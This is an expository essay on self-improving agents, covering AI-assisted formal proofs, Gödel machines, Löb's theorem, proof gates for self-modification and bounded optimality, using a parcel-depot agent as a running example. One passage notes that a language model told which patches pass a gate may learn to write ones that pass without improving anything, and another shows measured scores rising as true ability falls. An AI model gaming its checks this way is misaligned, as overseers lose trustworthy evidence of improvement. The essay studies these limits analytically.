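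Claude's library proofs establish less than the seL4 proof does, so these figures don't mean that Claude did the work of seL4 123 times over. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs show only that certain test programs don't crash, and a program can return wrong answers without crashing. A closer comparison comes from the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a language's software that rejects programs with unsafe uses of memory. The proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language Sergey used. That is four or five times as fast. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had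 to supply the new proof strategies.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, so Claude averaged almost two theorems a minute. Claude could build on decades of published mathematics, including the original 1995 proof, so these figures don't measure the effort of discovering the argument from nothing.

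Much smaller budgets also work, but more slowly. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) had Claude formalise the main result of a short, recent paper in financial mathematics, a field he says he knows little about. Claude ran almost continuously for three weeks on a single subscription and wrote over 100,000 lines, while Traytel mostly just encouraged it to keep going. This took longer than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, probably in large part because the project had less computing power.

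These projects all succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often a search fails. EconoTimes mentions targets in the library project that Claude couldn't prove. A failed attempt can be hard to learn from, because a checker reports which step is wrong but not whether the approach is hopeless. An agent that uses a learned prover therefore still has to decide when to give up.

For the depot agent, the change is large but doesn't remove the time pressure. A three-week search for a proof can be worthwhile if the new planner will run for years, but it is no use to an agent that has to decide within half an hour whether to go to the supermarket.

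### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

The proofs that have become easier to produce are about precisely defined things, such as programs, machine instructions and numbers. For the libraries, existing fuzz tests made clear what counted as a failure, and the team had a formal model of the processor and how Linux behaves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions.

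Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote 77,700 lines of verified security software. The verifier confirmed 49,280 statements about the software, but three defects still got through. In one, the code for an encryption scheme always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only in some cases. The proofs were valid, but the statements they proved didn't rule out this mistake. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone has formally verified it, since people mean many different things by the term.

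Suppose the depot agent wants to prove that its new planner returns the same routes as the old one, in at most two minutes, for every list of up to 500 parcels. This is a statement about code, and a learned prover has a reasonable chance of proving it. A Gödel machine needs a much broader specification before it can accept the new planner, because its target theorem covers the agent's whole future. The agent also needs axioms about how many more lists will arrive and what an early or late list is worth.

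For some rewrites, the agent has to prove little about its environment. If the new planner returns the same routes sooner, and the agent has an axiom that finishing sooner never lowers utility, it doesn't need to know anything about traffic. It still has to show that the switch takes less time than it saves, and that the new program can find later rewrites at least as well as the old one. Both are mostly questions about code. Requiring a proof is therefore most practical for rewrites that make a program faster without changing what it does.

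A planner that chooses different routes is much harder to justify, because its value depends on the roads. The agent's proof has to work for every probability distribution its axioms allow. If that set is very broad, it will probably include one under which the new routes are the congested ones, and then the theorem can't follow from the axioms. The agent can narrow the set with stronger axioms. Schmidhuber mentions the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute, and the assumption that the current input always identifies the state of the world. The second assumption would make proofs much easier to find, but it is false for the depot, because today's parcel list and traffic report don't contain everything relevant about the roads.

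Better provers alone can't ensure that the agent's axioms are true or that its utility function is complete. A language model could write axioms about traffic as easily as it writes proofs, but a proof checker can't verify that those axioms are true. If the utility function leaves out the drivers' working hours, a learned prover may quickly find a valid proof that the agent should install a planner whose routes take 16 hours to drive.

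## Which improvements can never be proved, however long the search runs?

Some improvements can't be proved from the agent's axioms, even if the axioms are true and the agent can search forever. Better provers don't help with these, because they shorten the search only for proofs that exist. Moser and colleagues show this in a simple mathematical model of self-improvement, and Lean has checked the proofs of their three main theorems.

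### A candidate that depends on the gate's answer

In the model, every agent is a program with a true score, which may be impossible to compute. The agent proposes a candidate to replace its current program, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The gate can use proofs, tests or a trained model, but it must be a program that always stops and gives an answer.

A gate is sound if it accepts only candidates whose true score is higher than the current program's, and complete if it accepts every such candidate. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete, but by Theorem 1 no gate can have both.

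The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and a full description of itself. When it receives the input 0, it runs the gate on itself and then does one of two things:

- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0. Its score is 0, so the gate has accepted a candidate that is no improvement and is not sound.
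- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1. Its score is 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

A depot agent's version would be a planner that produces excellent routes if the gate would reject it and sends every van to the harbour if the gate would accept it.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, provided some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds a specific candidate on which the gate fails.

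This is a worst-case result, and a depot agent that tries ordinary speed-ups is unlikely to find such a planner by chance. The risk is greater if whatever writes the candidates can predict which ones will pass the gate. For example, a language model that is told which of its patches pass may learn to write patches that pass without being improvements.

Theorem 2 also rules out a searcher that returns an improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the proposals. An agent needs only one good rewrite, so such a searcher might have replaced a gate that judges every candidate correctly. In the proof, the first proposal is a trick candidate and all the others are copies of the current program. The trick candidate runs the searcher, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose it and 1 if it didn't. If the searcher chooses the trick candidate,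 that candidate is not an improvement. If the searcher chooses a copy or gives up, it misses the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. If it always stops, an ordinary program can work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more probable answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always stops with an answer, though the person may still be unreliable.

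### What a proof gate misses

A proof gate avoids the contradiction by being incomplete. If its axioms are true, it accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many of them.

A program can list every provable improvement by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can list exactly the true improvements. To confirm that a candidate is better than a current program that scores 0, it would have to confirm that the current program never outputs 1. Running a program can show that it stops, but no general method can show that a program never will. The proof gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could list those along with the provable ones, and the list would be complete.

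For an example of an unprovable improvement, suppose the current program searches for a contradiction in the gate's own axioms and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the candidate outputs 1 without searching. If the axioms are consistent, the current program runs forever and scores 0, so the candidate is an improvement. But a proof of this would also prove that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out, because consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. The designer could add their consistency as a new axiom, but the enlarged set couldn't prove its own consistency either.

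Nobody would run a depot with either of those programs, and we can't tell from "infinitely many" how many useful rewrites an agent would miss by requiring proof. The faster planner may well be provably better. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. He adds that one can construct pathological environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

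### Checking everything within a time limit

These results depend on programs that may run forever. If the designer limits the running time and the number of proposals, the agent can try them all. Theorem 3 describes a searcher that gives each proposal a fixed number of steps and returns the first one that scores higher than the current program within that limit. Measured by this time-limited score, the searcher never returns a false improvement and always finds an improvement if the proposals include one.

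The trick candidate no longer works. It would have to run the whole searcher inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit for any one candidate, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

Exhaustive checking can take a long time. If the depot agent tests 100 planners for two minutes each, it needs three hours and 20 minutes. When the environment responds to the agent's actions, the agent also has to consider every possible response. With ten possible traffic reports after each of 20 decisions, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories. Moser and colleagues prove that the method still works in principle if the agent has an exact model of the environment with finitely many possible observations.

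Another option is to restrict the kinds of program the agent considers. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, studies an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule from a teacher and needs to know when it can safely stop asking. In one example, the agent knows that the rule depends in a simple way on the last three binary digits of the input, so three well-chosen questions determine every future answer. But Lu also proves that no general method can extract the information needed for such a guarantee from the code of arbitrary programs, so someone has to supply it or prove it for the particular case.

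### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

A searcher that is perfect for the time-limited score can still make an agent steadily worse, as in the earlier example with ten tasks. Moser and colleagues prove this for 2*k* tasks and *k* updates, for any positive whole number *k*.

At the start, the program solves all 2*k* tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes one of these tasks fast enough to count and breaks another. After *i* updates, the program solves *i* tasks quickly, fails *i* tasks and solves the rest slowly. Its measured score is *i* and its true score is 2*k* − *i*. With 100 tasks, *k* is 50 and the run looks like this:

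| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Over *k* rounds, the measured score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. This requires no attempt to predict or deceive the gate. The gate misses the damage because the tasks that break were already too slow to count toward the measured score. A sound proof gate for the true score would reject every update.

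Whether this is a loss depends on how useful late answers are. If the vans leave at 9:00 and a list that arrives at 9:05 is useless, the measured score is what matters, and the updates are improvements. But if the agent will later use the same planner overnight, when there is plenty of time, it has lost half of its ability.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the time limit short in ordinary rounds, for speed, and occasionally testing again with a much longer one. The longer test includes slow successes, so the agent can see that it has lost some. It also needs a copy of an earlier version to undo the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

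### Löb's theorem

If an agent requires proofs to approve rewrites and the new program will do the same, the agent also has to decide whether to trust proofs that the new program hasn't found yet. Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits how far the agent can trust them.

For any statement *P*, the theorem is:

*If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", then it can prove P.*

Here the system is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and "provable" means provable in that system. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that the condition is about what the system can prove about itself, not what people outside it believe about it.

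If the system is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Let *P* be "0 = 1". Then "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that claim, it can also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself. *S* means "if *S* is provable, then *P*".

1. If *S* is provable, the system can also prove that *S* is provable. From these two facts it can derive *P*. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *P* is provable".
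2. By assumption, the system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Combining this with step 1, it proves "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
3. That statement is *S*, so the system has proved *S*.
4. Because it has proved *S*, it can prove that *S* is provable. With the result of step 2, this gives *P*.

The argument requires no evidence for *P*, so a system that could prove its own reliability for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones.

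### Why an agent struggles to approve its successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the consequence for self-improving agents the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), analyze it in an agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action, which may be a rewrite, together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback action. The verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

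A designer can justify this agent by showing that it never does worse than the fallback. Every action it takes is either the fallback or an action it has proved to be at least as good, and proved statements are true.

Suppose the agent now wants to use the designer's argument to justify installing a successor with the same design and a better suggester. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take only fallback actions or actions with valid proofs. It can't check those proofs in advance, because they will depend on observations the successor hasn't made yet. It therefore needs the general principle that if the successor proves an action is good, the action is good.

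If both programs use the same axioms, this is the self-trust that Löb's theorem makes dangerous. If the agent adopts the principle as an axiom, it can prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. In the depot, it could prove that sending every van to the harbour is no worse than using the old planner. Without the principle, the agent can't use the designer's argument and may be unable to approve an obviously safe successor.

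Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem, and a second one. A Gödel machine compares a rewrite with continuing to run its current program, which could itself accept later rewrites on the basis of proofs. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that the current program could use a contradiction in them to "prove" anything, and might then, by luck, install the best possible software. It therefore can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than keeping the current program.

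The relaxed target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite be no worse, may sometimes avoid this. If the agent can show that the old and new programs will make the same later decisions, any doubt about those decisions affects both programs equally. A rewrite that changes how the agent searches for or accepts proofs is much harder to justify this way.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a story about a button to show what goes wrong if an agent simply trusts its successors. The agent wants someone to press the button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

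The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that a still later version will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

An agent with standard axioms and no self-trust principle can't complete this argument, so it presses the button if that is its fallback action. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the mistake, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a fix for the obstacle mustn't bring the paradox back.

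One objection, in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, is that the argument needs an endless chain of successors. Each version relies on the next, but nothing shows that the chain ends with a version that presses the button. If there is a last step, some version has to press the button by then. This makes the paradox less worrying for an agent with a finite life. If every delay also causes a loss, as it does at the depot, waiting is worse than acting now. But the self-trust principle is still unsafe to add as an axiom, even with a deadline or a loss from delay, because by Löb's theorem it would make the axioms inconsistent.

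### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be a standard set of axioms for mathematics. *T*<sub>1</sub> adds the principle that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same principle for *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, because it can trust *T*<sub>6</sub> but not *T*<sub>7</sub>. After seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't justify another rewrite in this way. A designer could start with *T*<sub>1,000,000</sub>, but the agent would still reach *T*<sub>0</sub> after a million rewrites.

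Fallenstein found a more promising arrangement, an infinite sequence of true theories in which each one trusts the next. An agent that uses it can keep approving successors indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that a property holds at every time, where the agent can check the property at any given time. "Up to time *t*, the agent hasn't destroyed the world" is such a property. The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't fit, because no amount of waiting could disprove it. Fallenstein and Soares also fit a comparison of total rewards into this form, provided that later rewards count for less and the agent can compute every quantity exactly, which is a strong assumption about the world outside the processor.

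*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can describe their environment as a network of causes and effects with a particular structure.

An agent can also stop requiring certainty. Demski and his colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. These approaches may suit real agents better, but Fallenstein and Soares report that one early system designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

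### Does a limit on proof length help?

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent only has to trust proofs short enough for it or its successor to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a version of the theorem still applies to such an agent.

Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "an agent with a budget of *k* characters will accept this successor". Suppose a system can prove, for all *k* at once:

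*If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).*

Critch proves that the system can then prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The length limit *f*(*k*) has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, with an allowance for the extra length needed to write proofs about proofs. The logarithm appears because the number of digits needed to write *k* grows with the logarithm of *k*. A budget of a billion characters takes ten digits to write, so a proof about that budget can easily fit within it.

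For a single fixed limit on proof length, an agent can justify trusting its short proofs by brute force. It writes out every text up to that length and checks whether any of them proves *P*. If it finds a proof, it has *P*, and otherwise there is no short proof to trust. But with 50 possible characters and a limit of only 100, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> texts to check. The agent wants one short argument that covers every limit, but Critch's theorem shows that such an argument would prove the statement in question for all large limits, whether or not it was true.

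The same theorem can also make cooperation possible. Critch considers two copies of a program called FairBot, which can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other will cooperate, and otherwise refuses. The two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough, although it looks as if each will wait for the other until the search runs out. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. The theorem applies because if there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. Self-trust is safe here because the programs make the statement true once they have proved it, which doesn't happen with a statement such as "the harbour bridge is open".

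Nobody knows how large *k* has to be for a realistic proof system. Critch's proof relies on assumptions about how compactly a system can describe its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of these assumptions with a proved bound. Under this bound, the length of a proof about another proof grows no faster than a fixed power of the original proof's length. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, so an engineer can't yet calculate whether an agent's budget is large enough for the theorem to apply.

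### Do humans face the same limits?

Schmidhuber isn't worried by unprovable improvements. If there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, he writes, "then humans cannot do much either". He answers the objection that theorem proving is hard the same way, since people also struggle to find some proofs.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human mathematicians can prove things that no machine could prove from the same axioms. But people don't need a proof before they change something. A depot manager can try the new planner for a week, see that the lists are ready sooner, and keep it. If the improvement is real but unprovable, the manager gets a benefit that the Gödel machine misses. The manager will also keep some bad planners that happened to do well during the trial. The fact that humans and machines can prove the same theorems doesn't settle whether requiring proof is better, because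 that depends on how the improvements it misses compare with the mistakes a looser rule lets through.

A Gödel machine's problem solver can also act without proof, and could run the trial week if its default policy allowed it. But afterward the machine would still need a theorem before it could make the new planner part of its program. The results would help only if the machine had axioms linking a good week to good performance later.

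### Unprovable, or just a long proof?

Suppose the depot agent expected to find a proof in an hour and has now searched for three. The new planner may not be an improvement, in which case there is no proof that it is, provided the axioms are true. It may be an improvement that the agent can't prove from its axioms. Or there may be a proof that takes four hours to find.

The agent can look for a disproof at the same time, and stop if it proves that switching would be no better. It may also recognise a familiar obstacle, such as a target theorem that would imply the consistency of the agent's own axioms. But no program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists, so the agent can't rule out every hopeless search in advance.

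If an agent has a deadline, its old program keeps running for now whether an improvement is unprovable or its proof arrives too late. Schmidhuber makes the same point about any realistic Gödel machine, which can't benefit from improvements it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. The difference matters when the agent decides whether to keep searching. If the proof takes four hours and the agent has searched for three, one more hour will give the depot a faster planner for years. If no proof exists, the agent will lose that hour and every later hour it spends searching.

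## What does bounded optimality ask of an agent that is short of time?

Bounded optimality measures a program by how well it performs on the machine that runs it, while its environment keeps changing. Russell and Subramanian proposed it after criticizing three older standards of rationality. One of these, calculative rationality, aptly describes an agent that insists on proof.

### Right in the end, possibly too late

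A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. This leaves it no time to work out which action that is, so no such agent exists except in trivial environments.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. The chess program that ignores its clock is calculatively rational, although it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose its move.

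Metalevel rationality is another name for Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations to run and action to take afterwards, but the definition leaves out the time spent finding that combination.

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that gives the best results its machine can achieve. Some of its decisions may be poor, because a program that improved each of them might be too slow overall.

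Suppose the depot agent has ten minutes to produce a list of stops. If it were perfectly rational, it would have the best list immediately. If it is only calculatively rational, it may not finish the best list for the 9:00 traffic until noon. If it were metalevel rational, it would plan for exactly the right number of minutes, but it would have to find that number without using any time. To be bounded-optimal, it has to run the planner that does best on average out of all those its computer can run.

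An agent that must prove every action good before taking it is calculatively rational at best. A Gödel machine does better because it keeps following its default policy while it searches, but it may still find a proof only after most of the benefit has gone.

An agent can lose nearly all of its reward by reaching the right decision too late. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake. In one version of the training, the game waited while the model reasoned. They then tested that model in games that moved on after it had written a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text). Under high time pressure, it lost at least 97 per cent of its reward on every task.

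### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L<sub>M</sub>*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

*M* is the machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. *V* is the average utility that program *l* achieves on *M* in those environments, weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" means the program with the highest *V*.

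Perfect rationality uses a similar formula, but it ranges over agent functions instead of programs. An agent function assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. It is feasible on *M* if some program running on *M* produces those actions at the right times. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires a program that gets the answer eventually. The best chess move is computable in every position, but no ordinary computer can find it every time within tournament time limits. The perfectly rational agent function is therefore usually not feasible.

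A bounded-optimal program always exists for a machine with finite memory, because there are only finitely many programs to compare. In *Defining Intelligence*, a published conversation, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can actually find the best program.

The definition does not require the program to prove anything, including that it is the best one. A proof gate belongs in the program only if it raises *V*.

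### When the agent knows what delay costs

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple kind of agent. The agent has several decision procedures, each of which takes a known time *t* and recommends an action. Each procedure's quality, *q*, is the expected reward from taking its recommended action immediately.

With a known deadline, the best program runs the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount *c*, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the procedure's quality and *t* is its running time in seconds.

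As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an agent can decide whether to install a new planner in three ways. It can guess, which takes 1 second and has quality 0.6. It can run a test, which takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.8, or find a proof, which takes 60 seconds and has quality 1.0. With a deadline in 30 seconds, it should test. With a cost per second, the values are:

| Cost per second, *c* | Guess | Test | Prove |
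|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.940 |
| 0.01 | 0.590 | 0.750 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | −5.000 |

Proving beats testing if 1.0 − 60*c* is more than 0.8 − 5*c*, which holds when *c* is below about 0.0036. Guessing beats testing if *c* is above 0.05, and between those two values the agent should test. So proving stops being the best choice once a minute's delay reduces the payoff by about 0.22, roughly a fifth of what a correct decision is worth.

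These thresholds depend heavily on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of a correct decision worth 1 and a 20 per cent chance of a mistake worth 0. If the mistake instead damages the agent's own checks and is worth −10, the quality of testing falls to −1.2 and guessing to −3.4. If keeping the old planner is worth 0 and takes no time, proving is now the best choice when *c* is below about 0.017, and keeping the old planner is best above that. The example also assumes that the proof always arrives after 60 seconds, which is not guaranteed with any real proof searcher.

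### When the deadline could come at any time

An agent that doesn't know its deadline may do better by running several procedures in turn. Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent, like the mail sorter, gets a signal called a herald when the deadline arrives, and then acts on its best answer so far. The value of a sequence of procedures is the quality of the best answer available at each stage, multiplied by the probability that the deadline comes during that stage, and summed over all the stages.

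In their example, the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the agent runs all three in order, it has:

- no answer for the first 2 seconds;
- an answer of quality 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10;
- an answer of quality 0.5 from 7 to 10 seconds, which contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

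The total is 0.25. The slowest procedure adds nothing because it would finish after 14 seconds. If the agent ran only that procedure, it would finish after 7 seconds and the value would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The middle procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so the sequence doesn't improve on the best single procedure here. But it does reduce the agent's chance of having no answer, from 50 per cent with the middle procedure alone to 20 per cent.

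The advantage can be much larger when the procedures differ more in speed. Suppose the agent that can guess, test or prove has a deadline that is equally likely to come at any time in the next 100 seconds. If it only tries to prove, it finishes after 60 seconds and the value is 0.40. If it guesses, then tests, then proves, it finishes the three steps after 1, 6 and 66 seconds, and the value is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 1.0 = 0.85. The first two steps delay the proof by only 6 seconds and give the agent something to act on while it searches.

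Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality and ends with the best one. Adding a better procedure at the end never lowers the value. In this model, an agent can therefore always put the search for a proof last without losing value. This assumes that the processor has nothing else to do and that delay before the deadline does not reduce the value.

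They tested these methods in a simulation of the mail sorter. The machine could choose from 40 neural networks that took 1 to 40 seconds to run. Slower networks were more accurate, but with diminishing returns. The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the intervals between letters became less regular, because a single network is suited to only one length of interval.

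### When the best answers are the slowest

These calculations assume that each procedure has a single runtime and a single quality. A real procedure may take longer on some problems than others, and its answer may matter most on the slow ones.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied this in *Late but Valuable* with the language model Claude Haiku 5.5. The model had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and if its answer was late, the system rejected the sample. In a test without deadlines, reasoning before answering cut the average loss relative to the best possible decision from 0.268 to 0.057.

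With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, much of this benefit came too late. Across 1,200 decisions, the reasoning mode's late answers would have improved on rejection by about 0.25 on average, while its on-time answers improved on it by about 0.05. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have gained 0.53, but none met the deadline.

Reasoning delivered less than half as much value as answering directly. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrive in time had given about the same estimate for both modes. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, this method again gave too high an estimate for reasoning, but the ranking of the two modes did not replicate.

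Barazandeh and colleagues explain the error with an example. Suppose an answer is worth 0.2 on average and half of the answers arrive in time. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.1. But if the answers that arrive in time are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the agent gets 0.025 on average.

An agent that searches for proofs could make the same mistake. Its quickest proofs may justify only small speed-ups, while switching to a much better planner that chooses different routes requires a long proof about traffic. If the agent then judged the search by its average proof time and average gain per rewrite, it would overestimate how useful the search is.

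### Doubling the time limit

A program designed for one deadline may do badly with another. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that doesn't have to be designed for a particular deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far.

Of the procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, none fits into 1 second, only the fastest fits into 2 or 4 seconds, and the slowest fits into 8. The universal program therefore runs the fastest procedure twice and then the slowest. On the original machine, it finishes the slowest after 11 seconds, too late for any deadline within 10 seconds. Its value is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence.

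On a machine four times faster, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine takes 2 seconds to reach quality 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5, so the universal program on the faster machine is at least as good at every moment.

A machine four times faster is always enough, by the same reasoning that gave the factor of four in the time bound for BIOPS. If a program tuned to a particular deadline takes *t* seconds, the universal program's time limits, up to and including the first one long enough for that program, add up to less than 4*t*. A machine four times faster can run through them all within *t* seconds. If the programs inside the universal program need a machine *k* times faster to be optimal, a machine 4*k* times faster is enough.

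This method applies to any contract algorithm, one whose running time must be set in advance and which may return nothing useful if stopped early. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits Russell and Zilberstein with the idea of running such an algorithm repeatedly with longer limits. If each limit is double the last, an agent that has to stop after an hour has completed a run of at least 15 minutes, a quarter of the time it had. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) describes this factor of four as the extra processor speed needed to make up for not knowing the deadline.

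No other schedule improves on this factor in the worst case, and under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve it, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). The worst case for doubling comes just before a run ends. For example, runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes, so an agent stopped just before minute 31 has completed no run longer than 8 minutes. If the agent is searching for a proof, even its completed runs may have found nothing.

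The universal program also needs information about when to stop. If the deadline is random, Russell and Subramanian's theorem requires a herald, a signal that announces the deadline. They don't treat the case in which the deadline passes without warning, such as when a rival publishes first.

If the penalty for delay is known, someone has to give the universal program an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program for that penalty would have reached by the time it acted. The universal program stops as soon as it has an answer at least that good.

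Suppose each second of delay lowers the value by 0.03 for the agent that can guess, test or prove. The best program on the original machine tests, for a value of 0.65, so the aspiration level is 0.8. On a machine four times faster, the universal program completes its first test after 2 seconds and stops, for a value of 0.74. Without the aspiration level, it might continue until it had a proof, which would take 19.5 seconds and reduce the value to about 0.42. But to set the aspiration level, the designer must already know how well the best program would do.

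### Thinking about how long to think

If working out how long to deliberate also takes time, the agent should consider how long to spend on that too, and so on. Das (2006) describes this regress in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, using the economist Conlisk's notation. If *P* is the original problem, *F*(*P*) is the problem of solving *P* while accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. But solving *F*(*P*) also uses resources, which leads to *F*(*F*(*P*)) and then *F*(*F*(*F*(*P*))).

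Reasoning about how to deliberate can be harder than the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that dividing limited deliberation among several possible actions is NP-hard, even when each action is extremely simple to evaluate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) describes a similar result for an agent that divides its time among several searches for a plan. Finding the best division is NP-hard if the agent doesn't know the deadlines in advance, but much more manageable if it does.

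*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) finds that, for one broad class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning takes at most polynomially longer than planning. This increase is modest in theory but still too large in practice. The agent also has to decide how to divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which adds another level to the regress.

Russell and Subramanian's answer is to do the optimisation at design time. The designer looks for the program, including its quick rule for ending deliberation, that gives the best results. The running program follows that rule without checking whether another would be better, so there are no further levels of deliberation.

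Training can do part of the designer's work. Schneider and colleagues also trained the model in games that kept running while it reasoned, gradually increasing their speed from a slow start. They added each new state of the game to the model's input as it reasoned. When the time between game updates fell from 400 tokens to 50, this version lost 18 per cent of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31 per cent on a new kind. It had learned when to stop thinking and act, without a separate calculation for each move. Schneider and colleagues don't show that it was the best possible program, but it did far better than the model trained without regard to time.

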